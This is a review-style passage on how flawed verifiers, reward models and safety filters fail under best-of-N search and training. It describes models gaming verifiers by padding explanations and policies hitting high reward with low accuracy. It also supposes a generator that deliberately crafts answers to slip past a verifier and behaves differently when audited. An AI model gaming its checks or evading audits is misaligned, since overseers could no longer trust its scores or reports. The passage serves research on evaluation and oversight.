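*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors on a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. A list of access rules allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The model has to explain each decision by naming the features that account for it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the program can find every smallest set of features that settles a decision. The true score rewards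 naming the features in such a set and penalizes naming irrelevant ones.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of several flawed verifiers. Before this training, the model's true score was 0.731 on rules it never trained on. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs. The verifiers' own scores come from smaller samples taken during training.

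| Verifier used in training | Its own final score | True final score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Program with one rule missing | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.814 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% at random | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% at random | 0.456 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |
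| Checks that no needed feature is missing | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Checks that the named features settle the decision | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |

The verifiers in the last two rows give scores that are too high, because naming extra features never lowers a score. The model learned to pad its explanations, and in the last row the average number of features named rose from between five and six to about eight. In the second-to-last row, the verifier's score on the full test set was 0.940, while the true score was 0.667.

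Random misreading makes a verifier too harsh on average. Arunkumar and colleagues describe the effect as dilution of the training signal, but some of the results were worse than that suggests. With 30% misreading, the model ended at 0.641, as low as under the generous verifiers and well below its starting point. A developer would get more warning from the noisy verifier, whose own score ended at 0.456, than from the generous verifiers, which gave near-perfect scores to a model that had become worse. A harsh verifier did no harm when it still ranked explanations well, as the program with a missing rule did.

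Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The verifier in the last row did so 21% of the time and the one with 30% misreading did so 31% of the time, yet the two did similar damage. In a formula fitted after the runs, generous verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones for the same amount of misranking.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. In a second implementation, ten runs with the last verifier lost between 0.017 and 0.096 relative to training with the exact program, compared with about 0.22 originally. The loss exceeded two standard errors in seven of the ten runs. The researchers could not explain why the loss shrank. The largest model had about 4 billion parameters.

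Training can also shift a generator's outputs away from those its verifier judges accurately. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* with GPT-2 XL, an old language model, on a toy task in which it had to apply a hidden rule to five numbers to produce five others. They trained a verifier to score samples from the original generator, then used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. When the original samples varied little, the verifier judged them well but was inaccurate on the trained generator's outputs, even though training included a penalty for drifting from the original. Best-of-N would instead have drawn its candidates from the original generator, whose samples the verifier had learned to judge.

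Setlur and colleagues still argue for verifiers. On MATH, best-of-N with a learned verifier was as accurate as a model trained to imitate search traces, while using about an eighth of the test-time compute. They suggest addressing the failure in the toy setting by training the verifier on more data as the compute budget grows.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies trained against current process reward models reached reward scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

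Selecting answers with a weak verifier is safer than training the generator on it when the verifier's errors are consistent, because training teaches the generator to produce the overrated answers on every question. Random errors, however, do more damage in selection than in training.

### When selected answers become training data

The two uses are often stages of one process. Setlur and colleagues describe the common practice of sampling many solutions from a model, keeping the correct ones and fine-tuning a model on them. In their toy task, they used an exact check to choose which solutions to keep. If a weak verifier is used instead, the wrong solutions it accepts become training examples.

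Suppose 20% of a generator's answers to some type of question are correct, 5% contain errors the verifier never detects, and 75% contain errors it usually detects. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers, all of the answers with undetected errors, and 5% of the other wrong answers. In each round, a developer trains the generator on the accepted answers until it produces the three kinds of answer in exactly the same proportions.

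| Rounds of training | Correct | Unnoticed errors | Ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| 1 | 67% | 19% | 14% |
| 2 | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| 3 | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| 10 | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| 20 | 33% | 67% | 0% |

Accuracy improves substantially in the first two rounds, which is why developers use the method. It then falls because the verifier accepts the unnoticed errors slightly more often than it accepts correct answers. Real fine-tuning copies its examples less exactly, so the speed of the decline is only illustrative. Setting N to 1 at any stage does not remove the errors, because they are now in the model's weights. To reverse them, a developer would have to know which training examples a learned verifier had selected.

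Errors can also persist without any change to the weights. Wahi describes a production system that revised its own prompt to satisfy a language-model judge. One revision raised the judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Such a prompt affects every later answer until someone removes it, though people can at least read it.

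### Safety filters as verifiers

A safety filter is also a verifier, since it judges whether an answer is harmful. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) examines systems that combine a filter with a reward model. Such a system samples N answers, discards those the filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward score. If every answer fails the filter, the system returns none.

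The system returns an unsafe answer when the filter accepts it by mistake and the reward model scores it above every safe answer that passed. Selecting the highest-scoring answer can turn a rare filter error into a common result. If each sample has a 1% chance of being an unsafe answer that passes the filter and outscores all possible safe ones, the system returns an unsafe answer 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 500. A filter that let through half as many such answers would only double the number of samples needed to reach the same risk.

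Wachi and colleagues tested this on 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each prompt, and Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety model, filtered them. They used a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark as the ground truth for which answers were unsafe. They compared two reward models on the same answers with the same filter verdicts. The table gives the share of returned answers that were unsafe, and its last two columns split the N = 256 figure by cause.

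| Reward model | N = 1 | N = 256 | No safe answer passed | Unsafe answer outscored safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

More search made the output less safe with one reward model and safer with the other. Everything else was the same, so the difference comes from how the two models ranked the answers that passed. One possible reason is that a reward model that scores answers for helpfulness can rank complying with a harmful request above refusing it.

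The increase with Beaver is modest, and the experiment doesn't show what happens beyond 256 samples. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so some of the "unsafe" answers may have been harmless. Even so, a developer who had tested only the filter would have seen the same error rate for both systems.

Wachi and colleagues tested a more cautious selection rule, similar to the earlier pessimistic methods. It limited the increase in unsafe answers with the Beaver reward model, but with Skywork it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time at N = 256, more often than plain selection did. A cautious rule limits the reward model's influence on selection, whether that influence would make unsafe answers more or less likely.

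### Capability tests at small budgets

Developers and governments test models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, before deciding how to release them. If more test-time compute makes a model more capable, the test result depends on how much compute the test uses. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of 1,000. A test with ten attempts has a 1% chance of seeing at least one success, while someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance.

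The weakness of a verifier offers little protection against cyberattacks, because an attacker can usually tell whether an intrusion worked and so has a nearly perfect verifier. Coverage, the share of tasks that at least one sampled answer solves, is therefore the relevant measure of the danger. It keeps rising with more samples after the accuracy of the selected answers on ordinary questions has levelled off.

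*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes two cases for methods that a model learns in training, such as long chains of thought or teams of agents. Suppose a model was trained with at most 100,000 tokens per task. If its performance stops improving at about that length, evaluators can find its limit by testing at the training budget. If it is still improving at a million tokens, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, testing at the training budget will not find the limit.

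Tillman measures from the budget that covers 99% of the compute used in training, because a few unusually long tasks could distort the comparison. A model that keeps improving up to 20 times that budget has an extrapolation ceiling of 20. Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had little ability to improve beyond that budget, and that developers began to master it only in the past year. Tillman also thinks this ability makes it much harder to test for dangerous capabilities.

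Outsiders can't easily check whether a test-time budget exceeds those used in training, because companies rarely publish how much compute each training task used. But they can measure whether larger budgets help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks went unsolved with a budget of 10 million tokens but were solved with 50 million. Newer models also gained more from extra compute, so a test with a fixed budget understates their abilities by a growing margin. These results may not hold outside cybersecurity. They also don't establish compute extrapolation in Tillman's sense, since the models may have used budgets that large in training.

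MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also finds that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, so a budget that was generous for last year's models may be too small for this year's. In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown proposes that evaluators publish performance as a curve against compute instead of as a single number, and that companies' safety frameworks account for realistic high-compute use. Such a curve shows measured performance only up to the largest budget tested. Performance at larger budgets has to be forecast, and there is little basis for a forecast when a model fails at every tested budget.

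### Mistakes and intentions

In nearly all the selection experiments, the generator attempted the question without tailoring its answer to the verifier. Wrong answers passed because the generator happened to make mistakes that the verifier was prone to miss. The model that Arunkumar and colleagues trained did learn to pad its explanations, but only because padding earned reward, and it could learn this without any information that a verifier existed.

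A generator that tries to get wrong answers accepted poses a different problem, and almost none of the experiments include one. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers. If a generator can produce 20 wrong answers and predict the verdict on each, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes, assuming the verdicts are independent. The 5% rate applies to mistakes made without regard to the verifier, so it is a poor guide to how often the verifier would accept answers chosen to get past it.

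Auditing such a generator is also harder. If it misleads on only 1% of questions, an audit of 100 answers has a 37% chance of including none of those questions. It might also behave differently when it detects an audit. Sampling more answers per question might not help, because they might all support the same wrong conclusion. The search would then have no honest answer to select, and a majority vote would select the wrong conclusion.

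Search can only return answers that the generator writes, but this limit gives no protection when the generator is disposed to write harmful ones. The experiments were not designed to test whether current models behave this way, and they don't show that they do. Their error rates are best read as estimates for a generator that makes mistakes but has no such disposition.

### Practices that the evidence supports

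The first precaution is to measure false acceptances on answers from the generator in use, and again whenever the generator changes. A small audit can expose a bad verifier, but passing one doesn't show that a verifier is good. If a verifier rejects all of 300 wrong answers, its false-accept rate is probably below 1%. But on a question that the generator solves 1% of the time, if a verifier has a 1% false-accept rate and a 90% true-accept rate, only 48% of the answers it accepts are correct. To lower the upper limit on the false-accept rate to 0.1%, the verifier would have to reject all of about 3,000 wrong answers. For verifiers that give scores, the audit should focus on the highest-scored answers, because a large search returns those.

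Developers should also plot true accuracy against N, using a grader that had no part in the selection. Testing on new questions with the same verifier would show whether the system had memorised old ones, but as Wahi notes, it would not detect a flaw in the verifier itself. The plot needs many questions, because at 80% accuracy a test with 100 questions has a standard error of four points, which could hide a moderate decline. Reducing the error to one point takes 1,600 questions. Separate curves for easy and hard questions are worth the extra effort, because accuracy can rise with N on one group while it falls on the other.

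The plot shows where to cap N. Once true accuracy levels off, more samples use extra compute and risk lowering accuracy. The cap has to cover the whole process, including repeated runs, because running best-of-16 ten times and keeping the highest-scored result applies the same selection pressure as best-of-160.

Finally, a system should be able to return no answer. Stroebl and colleagues found that when wrong answers are harmful, stopping after a few attempts is often better than searching until something passes. The option to return no answer helps only if the number of attempts is capped. Suppose the generator cannot solve a question and the verifier accepts 1% of its wrong answers. With 16 attempts, the system correctly returns nothing 85% of the time. With 256 attempts, it does so only 8% of the time and otherwise returns a wrong answer.
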